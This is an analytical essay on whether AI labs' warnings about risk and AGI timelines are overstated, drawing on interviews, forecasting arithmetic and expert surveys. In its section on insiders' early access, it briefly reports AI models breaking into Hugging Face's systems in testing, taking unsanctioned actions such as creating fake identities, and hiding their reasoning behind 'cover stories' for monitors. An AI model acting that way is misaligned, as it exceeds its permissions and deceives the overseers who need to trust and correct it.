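# Whether AI Labs' Warnings Exaggerate Risks and Timelines, and What Overstated Warnings Do

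## The question and what would count as exaggeration

Some of the gravest warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come from the companies that build it. Since 2023, executives and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said publicly that AI may soon outdo people at most intellectual work, that it may put many out of work, and that in the worst case it could kill everyone. These companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models, and most such labs are in or near San Francisco. Critics say a culture of fear and rivalry there makes advanced AI seem closer and more dangerous than it is. Others answer that insiders see the technology first, and that most forecasts have underestimated how fast it would progress.

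People who accuse AI labs of exaggeration may mean that lab culture leads insiders to expect danger sooner than the evidence supports, that the warnings of 2023 and 2024 were too strong, or that overstated warnings harm public trust and policy. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Researchers could have picked up their fears from one another and still be right. The warnings could have been too strong but done no damage because few people listened. An accurate warning can also do harm, for example by prompting governments to race for a powerful technology. Anyone who blames overstatement for a harm therefore has to compare the overstated warning with a measured one, rather than with silence.

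Much of the argument concerns timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, most often AGI or superintelligence. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Definitions of AGI vary, so two people who name different years sometimes disagree more about what the term means than about what will happen.

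The current quarrel dates from May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, left Google. He posted that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" (Neowin, *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, 2023). Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. In December 2023 Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the teaching company Coursera, told a US Senate forum that large companies were hyping fear to win rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026). By June 2026 critics were calling such warnings "doom marketing". The argument intensified in September 2026,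 after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely read post about extinction. By the middle of that month the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a general slowdown, while President Trump, Chinese authorities and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed their concerns as fearmongering (Martindale, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, 2026). Huang soon put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% (Hong, *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*, 2026).

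### Who makes the charge and who rejects it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, is most concerned with the consequences of the warnings. His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argues that talk of imminent AGI made the labs rich, drew attention away from present harms such as cybercrime, and may lead people to ignore warnings when AGI does arrive. Ng calls the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" and says that the industry encourages them to gain publicity and shape regulation. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the labs cannot build superintelligence, but that their belief that they are racing to build it makes them careless about the damage they do along the way. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies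 are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that the industry's culture makes people who work in it less reliable commentators on AI.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the charge that the warnings are marketing and blames the three-second clips that circulate on social media (The News International, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics*, 2026). Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He said that the staff's fear is real and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026). The writer Benjamin Todd rejects the charge as far as AI's abilities are concerned. He scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly all of them predicted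 slower progress than occurred.

The critics disagree about motive. Huang suspects ulterior reasons. Newport and Marcus think lab staff believe what they say, and Newport considers that belief the problem. Ng describes a process somewhere in between, which could happen without anyone lying. His letter to readers in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, lists rewards for alarm, including investors' interest and rules that burden competitors. Ng also reports having watched people start with mild statements, receive attention and praise for them, and grow more alarmist over time. After the first few steps, he says, they feel bound to stay consistent with what they said before.

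Ng adds in the same letter that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments on the merits should carry the most weight. That is the sensible way to treat motive here, because a warning can be exaggerated even when the person giving it is sincere, and right even when that person has shares to sell. Motive may be a reason to check a warning more carefully, but the warning still has to be judged on its merits.

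### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, and a harm forecast is a prediction of the damage AI will cause. The prediction that a model will find software flaws as well as a professional does is a capability forecast. The prediction that criminals will use such a model to shut down hospitals is a harm forecast, and it will come true only if criminals also get the model, want to use it that way, and get past the hospitals' defences. So a person can be right about capability and badly wrong about harm.

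The critics dispute different steps in the argument. Newport disputes the step about capability, because he thinks superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away". Marcus expects superintelligence to come eventually, and his main doubt is about the next step. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he writes that he has never seen anyone carefully explain how a superintelligent machine, even one that wanted to take over, would annihilate the whole species. Rapid progress in AI is strong evidence against Newport's position but has little bearing on Marcus's objection.

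For the same reason, Todd's scores, which cover things like test results and company revenue, cannot rule out every kind of exaggeration by the labs. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and that none has appeared. Forecasters who underestimated how fast the technology would advance were about right about its economic effects.

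### Three ways to overstate

A warning is overstated if it gives a higher probability, a greater harm or an earlier date than the evidence at the time supported. A warning can fail to come true without being overstated. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that doesn't show the forecast was too high. Whether it was depends on the evidence the forecaster had that morning, such as the clouds and the barometer reading.

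Probability causes the most confusion, because so many warnings come without one. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger endorsed this and then put the risk at somewhat over 10% over a longer period, ten years. Marcus's title flatly denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and Hubinger could agree that it probably won't without changing that estimate. To show that Hubinger overstated the danger, a critic has to argue for a lower number, as Ng did when he told the Senate forum that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century.

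Size is easier to compare, though the two sides often argue about different quantities. Amodei has predicted unemployment of 10% to 20% and the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs in fields such as coding, finance and law. Huang called the idea that AI would wipe out half of *all* jobs "ridiculous". That claim is far larger than Amodei's, which could be true even if Huang is right.

Dates are the easiest part of a prediction to check, when people give them. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted superhuman performance at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, treats this as the same forecast with a later date, and says that he offered Musk a million-dollar bet each time and got no reply. Many of the best-known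 warnings don't say when the danger will arrive, including the extinction statement of May 2023 and the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Newport's remark about missing innovations has no date either, so it is just as hard to refute.

When a person has made many forecasts, their calibration is a better check than any single outcome. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Human extinction can happen only once, so nobody can measure calibration on it directly. The most anyone can do is look at how the same people did on other questions.

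### Why quiet years settle little

AI did not cause a catastrophe in the three years after Hinton left Google. It is tempting to conclude that the people who warned of one were wrong, and the arithmetic shows how weak that inference is. Take two people who in 2023 gave different estimates of the chance of a catastrophe within ten years, one of them 10% and the other 50%. Assume for simplicity that the risk is the same every year. If *p* is the ten-year probability, the chance of getting through *n* years without the event is

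$$(1-p)^{n/10}$$

A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, which makes the chance of three quiet years 0.9 to the power 0.3, or 96.9%. A 50% risk over ten years is about 6.7% a year, which makes that chance 81.2%, so both people should have expected three quiet years. The outcome favours the lower estimate by the ratio of these chances, about 1.2 to 1. An observer who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should now favour the lower one by about 54 to 46.

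| Quiet years | Chance at "10% in ten years" | Chance at "50% in ten years" | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.9% | 81.2% | 1.2 to 1 | 54 to 46 |
| 5 | 94.9% | 70.7% | 1.3 to 1 | 57 to 43 |
| 10 | 90% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 64 to 36 |

The real disagreement is wider than this and even harder to settle by waiting. If Ng's odds are spread evenly over the century, the risk in any one decade is about ten million times smaller than 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range. Yet an observer who at first thought the two figures equally likely would favour Ng's by only about 51 to 49 after three years without a catastrophe.

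The assumption of constant risk favours the critics. Most people who fear superintelligence think the danger grows as AI improves, which puts most of the risk in the later years and makes early years without a catastrophe even weaker evidence against their warnings. But quiet years are strong evidence against a warning that gives a high probability and a near date. If someone had said in 2023 that catastrophe was 90% likely by 2026, the lack of one would favour the "10% in ten years" estimate over that one by nearly 10 to 1.

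Precautions also make it harder to infer from the absence of harm that a warning was exaggerated. A warning may lead people to take steps that prevent the harm, which makes the danger look as if it was never serious. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the year 2000 computer bug. Programmers feared that systems which stored the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. They spent years on repairs, and governments spent billions. The day passed with little disruption, and many people decided that the alarm had been foolish.

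This defence is open to abuse. If a disaster would prove the warning right and the absence of one would show that it worked, nothing could count against it. Defenders should have to name the precaution and explain how it stopped the harm. They can do this for the computer bug, because programmers rewrote the dates, but not for loss of control over a superintelligent system, because by Hubinger's own account Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning one. More likely, that harm did not occur because nobody had yet built a system capable of it. Safeguards against narrower dangers, such as help with making weapons, more plausibly deserve some credit. A warning can also bring a danger closer, which Marcus thinks happened when talk of AGI made governments want the technology.

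Forecasts with a date and a measurable outcome avoid most of these problems. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that some model will pass a named test by December, and another gives 20%. Either outcome favours one forecaster by 4 to 1, which is stronger evidence than ten quiet years provide in the table above. Five such results in the same direction would make the ratio 1,024 to 1 if the questions were independent, but the true ratio is much lower because one year of fast AI progress settles many of them at once. Still, the answers arrive within months, and precautions are unlikely to affect them, since hardly anyone tries to stop a model from doing well on a mathematics test. These forecasts are therefore a better test of whether people in the labs exaggerate. Because most of them concern capability, they test timelines well and predictions of harm much less well.

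## What people inside the San Francisco labs report

Most of the evidence on whether lab culture distorts how people form their beliefs comes from writers who have interviewed people inside the labs. These interviews can show what some insiders think and what reasons they give, but not whether their views are false. The interviewees also weren't chosen at random, so the interviews can't establish how common a view is.

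### Whom the writers interviewed

Jasmine Sun, a writer who lives in San Francisco, studies the city's AI workers by going to their parties and conferences. Sun also interviewed researchers at frontier labs off the record, for about an hour each, and described the conversations to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Some of the researchers were friends and others were acquaintances or strangers. When Sun asked what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school, most of them, whatever their politics, had no idea. According to Sun, nearly all of Sun's industry contacts expected mass job losses within a few years. Sun also said that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody was "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers.

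Those conversations helped prompt a New York Times essay, *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026), which reports that most of Sun's acquaintances in the industry expect the typical person to fare badly and have no remedy to offer. The essay drew on more than 50 interviews, according to Sun's newsletter post *notes on AI, labor, and China*, but the interviewees included economists and policy experts as well as technical researchers. Sun's phrase "most people I know" accurately describes the sample as one writer's circle, and people who agree to spend an hour discussing AI's effects probably think about them more than their colleagues do.

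Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI published in May 2025, draws on a broader set of sources. Hao interviewed more than 260 people who worked for the company or were close to it, according to Big Think. More than 90 were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, according to The Nation (2025), and Hao also used company memos and Slack messages. OpenAI gave Hao little direct access, which probably tilted the sample towards people with complaints. Hao also has a thesis, telling Scientific American in *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that the quest for AGI is "a faith-based idea". Some scenes in the book fit that thesis well, such as two company retreats where Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy that represented a deceitful superintelligence.

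In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributes this to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, but doesn't say how Axios found them or how many work at the companies. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought their executives no longer understood how severe the risks are. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back even when doing so is costly.

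Two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate exists, but they reveal little about how many of their colleagues agree. In a workforce of 5,000, even a view held by only 1% of staff would have 50 supporters.

### Hiring and social ties

A company can fill up with people who worry about AI by hiring those who already do, without changing anyone's mind. Most firms use the behavioural interview to check a candidate's basic social skills. Anthropic's carries more weight and focuses more on ethics, according to people who went through it and spoke to The Information, a technology news site. One engineer heard from a recruiter that only a small share of applicants get through it unscathed, and said that recruiters also ask many candidates' friends and former colleagues about the candidates' character. These sources are all unnamed, and none described a question about timelines. But because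 Anthropic's executives often talk about the dangers of superintelligence, an interview there about ethics probably favours candidates who already take those dangers seriously.

Applicants also self-select. Hao's chapter *Gods and Demons* describes online forums that urged people worried about AI to take jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind, where they could act as watchdogs. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post set off the September 2026 dispute, had worked at Anthropic for four months, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. That is a short time for a company's culture to change someone's views, though it may be long enough for someone to change their views after seeing its unreleased models.

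Selection also works in the other direction, because some of the most frightened people presumably never apply to the labs, or leave as Coxon did. Sun remarked that one might expect anyone who really foresaw such harm not to build the technology. A poll of lab staff would miss these people, as well as applicants who weren't worried enough to pass the interview.

Once people are hired, their social life can reinforce what they already believe. American Affairs' *Between Hype and History*, a review of a book of interviews with AI leaders, reports that all seven of Anthropic's founders once worked at OpenAI and that many researchers at rival labs know one another from university, earlier jobs or house parties. Hao describes a tighter circle among followers of effective altruism in Silicon Valley, who largely worked, lived, partied and dated with one another. The movement tries to calculate how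 to do the most good, and it ranks rogue AI among its top concerns. At Anthropic, Amodei gives monthly talks about the future of AI that staff call "Dario Vision Quests", and some researchers described the workforce to The Information as "cultish".

In a small group, it is hard to tell whether ten people who agree have each studied the question or have all listened to the same person. Close ties also exist in other fields, such as physics, and they don't make people wrong.

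### How a crowd can copy a mistake

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that many people could give a date for AGI but few had worked one out themselves. Their apparent agreement might all go back to "the same (e.g.) ten people", and anyone who counted their opinions as independent would become too confident. Clarke proposed that people say whose estimate they were repeating and how they had settled on it.

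The post linked to an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of two online forums about AI risk and effective altruism named whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on timelines. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with about twice as many mentions as anyone below them.

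A handful of people did have a large influence, but they disagreed with one another. One respondent recalled that Cotra's estimate was 2040 or 2050, while Kokotajlo's was five to seven years. The same respondent suspected they had overstated how independent their own view was, since much of it came from spending time around people with opinions. There may therefore have been more deference than the survey found. The respondents were volunteers from two forums, so the results can't be taken to represent lab staff.

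Economists use a simple model, called an information cascade, to explain how copying can mislead a group of sensible people. Suppose people decide one after another whether AGI will come soon. Each has one piece of private evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three. Each can see what earlier people chose, but not their evidence. If everything a person knows is evenly balanced between the two answers, they go with their own evidence.

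The first person has only their own evidence, so they follow it. Suppose the second person's evidence agrees, and they make the same choice. Even if the third person's evidence points the other way, it is one piece against two, so it makes sense to copy. The fourth person realises that the third would have copied regardless, learns nothing from that choice, and copies too, as does everyone afterwards. If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. Copying begins as soon as one answer leads by two, so yes, no, no isn't enough to start it.

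From an even position, the next two people are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and both wrong with probability 1/9. In the other 4/9 of cases they split and the position is even again. The chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is therefore

$$\frac{1/9}{4/9 + 1/9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

Adding more people doesn't reduce this. Copying still beats judging alone, since a person who relies only on private evidence is wrong one time in three. But it leaves nearly all of the group's evidence unused. If 101 people pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong about three times in 10,000. In the cascade, only 3.6 people on average contribute evidence before the copying starts. An outsider who hears a thousand people agree, and takes them for a thousand separate judgments, will feel almost certain when they should be 80% confident.

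The labs differ from this model in ways that make lasting mistakes less likely. Researchers hear one another's arguments as well as their conclusions, and a date such as 2032 conveys more than a yes or no. Cascades are also fragile, because the crowd's confidence rests on a lead of two pieces of evidence. One public fact on the other side, as informative as a single person's private evidence, is enough to make people use their own judgment again. New AI models provide such facts every few months, so a mistaken cascade about what AI can do should end fairly quickly. One about whether AI will kill everyone could last much longer, because no model release settles that question. A cascade can just as easily lead people to timelines that are too long.

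### Money and rivalry

People who worry about AI were already debating in 2019 whether the need for funding leads researchers to predict shorter timelines. Some argued that funders value a breakthrough expected soon more than one expected in 50 years, so the optimists get the grants. One of their examples was Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. The Human Brain Project, which he founded, attracted huge European funding, but no one had simulated a human brain by the end of 2019. They also argued that researchers in a field that depends on such promises have reason to punish doubters, as AI researchers had done when they shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for his criticism in the 1960s.

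Their opponents replied that researchers also had financial reasons to sound cautious. Funding for AI had collapsed before when hype wore off, and many in the field thought distant dates sounded more respectable. In 2018 both Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was nowhere close. Universities and think tanks also gain when a technology looks both promising and dangerous, because more people then want their advice. Many of those who said in 2019 that the world was underrating AI had money at stake, but the later record supports them.

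Equity raises a similar problem. Sun told 80,000 Hours that many young workers join labs because they expect AI to take away the economic power of anyone who doesn't own a share of it. A friend in a doctoral programme at Berkeley reported that about half of the cohort was finishing early to take lab jobs. These people held the belief before they owned shares, but owning shares gives them a reason to keep believing it, since AGI within a few years would make the shares far more valuable.

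If money distorts views inside the labs, it should push people towards early dates much more than towards high estimates of extinction risk, because employees could not benefit from their shares if everyone died. By September 2026 the labs also had a financial reason to sound reassuring. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them trying to persuade governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. Recruitment creates the opposite incentive. Sun thinks an executive who cares little about safety might pretend to care in order to attract the best researchers, who do care. That could distort what executives say in public without changing what researchers believe.

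Philanthropic money supported fear of AI more directly. Hao cites estimates that funding for AI safety research linked to effective altruism passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. More people then took up AI safety research, some for the money and some out of conviction. The sharp improvement from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3 also encouraged both the funding and the interest, so it is hard to say how much of the growth in interest the money caused.

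Worried people keep building AI mostly because of rivalry. Sun often heard researchers say that if their lab dropped out, the others would carry on. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher named Marks, who similarly cites commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The researchers' prediction has come true at least once. Early in 2026, Anthropic resisted the US Defense Department on safety grounds, and the department cut back its use of Anthropic's models. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

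Rivalry may also shorten researchers' predicted timelines, since a lab that can't see its competitors' unreleased work may overestimate their progress. But competition also makes labs work faster, which brings AGI closer, so a researcher who expects AGI sooner because of the race may be right.

### Early sight of unreleased models

Unlike the influences discussed so far, access to unreleased models gives insiders better information about AI itself. Lab staff use new models weeks before the public does and see early training results for later ones months ahead, according to Axios. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using Model 2, a system that was noticeably better at many internal tasks and that the company had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). An Anthropic mathematician later used an unreleased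 version of Claude, the company's AI model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Colleagues who had seen what that model could do had good reason to expect more from AI than people who knew only the public versions.

Insiders' views have also shifted in response to events. In 2026 OpenAI's models, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A source told Axios that the breach started a broader rethink at the labs about how to build larger models safely, which suggests that insiders' fear does not come only from parties and hiring. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake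 online identities.

Marks also said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, it may be because senior staff usually see more and what they learn worries them. But they have also spent longer in the culture and probably own more shares. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare staff of equal seniority who have different access to the newest models, and none of the published interviews does that.

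Insiders can also learn only so much from early access. A researcher who watches a model deceive its testers learns something about that model and about how well current safeguards work. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. That is a serious observation, and outsiders can't check it while the models stay internal. But there are several steps between a deceptive model in a test and the end of humanity, and insiders have much less of an advantage in judging those steps. Access should make them better at predicting next year's capabilities, and scored forecasts can test whether it does.

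### The same fears outside San Francisco

These fears are not rare among people outside San Francisco who know the technology equally well, which suggests that the city's culture did not produce them. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, share them, and neither depends on a San Francisco lab for a salary or a social life. Hinton, who is based in Toronto, came to fear AI after years of thinking that AGI was remote. Bengio, who works in Montreal, puts catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away, according to Landymore in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating*.

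London is even harder for the theory to explain. DeepMind was founded there in 2010 to build AGI, and its founders held their beliefs even when nearly every venture capitalist at first turned them down because the idea seemed absurd. Hassabis, one of the founders, signed the 2023 extinction statement and has repeatedly called for international action as AI nears superhuman ability. Effective altruism, which Hao treats as central to the fears in San Francisco, also came from Britain.

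A critic can answer that Toronto, Montreal, London and San Francisco belong to one network, where people read the same arguments and attend the same conferences. This theory is better than one about a single city, but it drops the parts of the original charge that depended on shared houses and local shares. The critic would also have to explain why people in the network disagree so much. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviewed AI leaders for *The Scaling Era*, asked roughly twenty people when AGI would arrive. Their answers ranged from 2025 to 2040, and some declined to give a date. The reviewer for American Affairs argues that mere hype would have produced more uniform answers. This argument has some force, but the book leaves out well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, and all its dates fall within about 15 years.

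LeCun had inside access for years as Meta's chief AI scientist without joining the consensus. He considers large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, a dead end. At NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, a reporter for The Atlantic found that many developers were thinking about the technology's everyday problems while its most prominent figures talked about catastrophe. Among San Francisco's venture capitalists and start-up founders, Sun says, "doomer" is an insult for someone who stands in the way of progress. The label carries less stigma inside the labs, so a researcher who worries about extinction may find much more sympathy at work than among people at start-ups.

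## How insiders' expectations compare with those of other experts and the public

If lab culture makes people expect faster progress or greater danger than the evidence supports, lab staff should give more extreme forecasts than outsiders who know the subject about as well. The surveys that come closest to testing this found little difference between people in the AI industry and other experts. But those surveys included few people from frontier labs, and the experts as a group expected much slower progress than the heads of those labs.

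### Industry members of the LEAP panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, began monthly surveys of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented the first results that November. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. FRI put the same questions to 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurately forecasting world events, and to about 1,400 members of the US public.

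FRI chose experts policymakers would likely consult, and gave extra weight to answers from the kinds of experts who were less likely to respond. It also pays panelists more when their forecasts are accurate, so those who exaggerate can expect to earn less.

FRI compared the four groups of experts in pairs, using questions whose answers showed who expected faster progress. The differences were statistically significant in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. FRI found no evidence that people at AI companies expected faster gains than economists did.

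However, only 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip maker. If half of the other experts gave a certain answer, about 15 of these 20 would have to give it for the difference to be statistically significant. LEAP is good evidence against a large gap between the AI industry and other experts, but it could easily miss a moderate gap between frontier labs and everyone else.

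The public differed from the experts much more clearly, predicting less progress in 71% of the comparisons and more in 21%. The median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, though they expected slightly less progress.

The lab leaders, by contrast, expected faster change than most of the panel. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, which most of the panel did not expect so soon. He has also forecast unemployment of 10% to 20% within one to five years, whereas the median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, more slowly than the past trend. Part of this gap may arise because journalists quote leaders' most striking remarks and nobody pays leaders for accurate forecasts.

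LEAP's industry members also sound calmer about jobs than Jasmine Sun's industry contacts. Sun's circle may be unusual, or people may make bolder claims at parties than in paid forecasts. LEAP asked its question in 2025, so opinion may also have shifted between the two sets of answers.

### The error in LEAP's "rapid progress" figure

FRI at first misreported one of the LEAP results that bear most directly on timelines. The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average answer was 23%, which FRI reported as the chance of rapid progress that the average expert saw. The critic Yarrow Bouchard noticed the error, and titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error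 in the LEAP survey*.

A predicted share of votes can be very different from a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely. The expert expects 95% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. The best answer to FRI's question is then

$$0.10 \times 95\% + 0.90 \times 15\% = 23\%$$

That is more than twice the expert's actual estimate. titotal suspected that many panelists had misread the question and answered with a probability, and one superforecaster admitted doing so. It is therefore unclear what the 23% measures.

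FRI corrected the wording. It defended the format by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, while a vote gives FRI a definite result to score. It also said that its main findings rest on many other questions, and titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate those findings.

### Estimates of danger

In May and June 2026 FRI asked the panel about an AI catastrophe, meaning one in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios:

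| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some researchers inside the labs give far higher figures. Evan Hubinger put the chance that every human dies within ten years at more than 10%. That is more than double the 5% that the panel gave, even assuming rapid progress, for a much less deadly event over a much longer period. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, also put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. But both chose to speak out, and a colleague who thinks the risk is 1% has less reason to. Their figures show that some well-placed insiders are much more worried than the typical LEAP expert, but not what the typical lab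 employee thinks.

The pattern was different for smaller disasters. FRI asked how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy rather than any link to AI, gave the highest figure, 70%. But in an earlier FRI study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they gave much lower odds of extinction than AI experts did.

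### What published AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run larger surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on the October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited everyone they could find who had published the previous year at any of six leading AI venues, and offered $50 for taking part. The 2,778 people who answered were 15% of those who received the invitation. The invitation described the subject vaguely to avoid attracting only people with strong views, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

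The survey gave different people one of three versions of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answers were 5% or 10%. The median was 5% in both industry and academia, so working for a company was not associated with greater fear. However, industry researchers were less likely to respond, and the category covers every kind of company.

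The region where researchers took their first degree made more difference. Those who took it in Asia gave a median 10% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America, and expected human-level machines about 11 years sooner than everyone else. This pattern would be unexpected if San Francisco's culture explained early dates and high risk estimates, though some of the researchers educated in Asia may have moved there since.

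Critics think the survey encouraged alarming answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that some questions assumed someone would eventually build machines able to do every task. Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Dietterich's objection applies to a question about long-run effects, for which respondents had to assume such machines would exist, but separate questions about extinction didn't include that assumption and drew similar answers. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because people with no mechanism in mind have little to base a number on. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a warning that people who state such odds are "just giving you their gut feeling".

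### Why so few researchers name extinction as their top worry

A survey by a University College London team seems to contradict these results. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, which did not make the top ten, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Ananya Karanam, who read and sorted most of the answers, calls the result a corrective to media hype. Nature cited the survey in an April 2026 article on whether warnings of AI doom are realistic.

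Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) misstates the result in its title. The question allowed only one answer, so the 3% leaves out any researcher who was very worried about extinction but slightly more worried about misuse. Answers were widely scattered, and by the post's own figures even the most common worry, malicious use, drew only 11%.

People can also worry less about something they give a 5% chance than about something they consider almost certain, as the AI Impacts respondents did within a single survey. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern 11 possible problems deserved, 86% said that false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, the highest share for any problem. A catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by extreme concern.

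Even so, the 3% is a reason to doubt how firmly researchers believe the 5%. Taken literally, a 5% chance that everyone dies means an expected 400 million deaths, which should outrank nearly any other worry. Many researchers may say 5% just to mean that extinction is unlikely but they can't rule it out. Neither survey is good evidence that most AI researchers live in fear of extinction, or that most dismiss it.

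### How wording moves the answers

The AI Impacts survey also shows how much a date can depend on the question. One group estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

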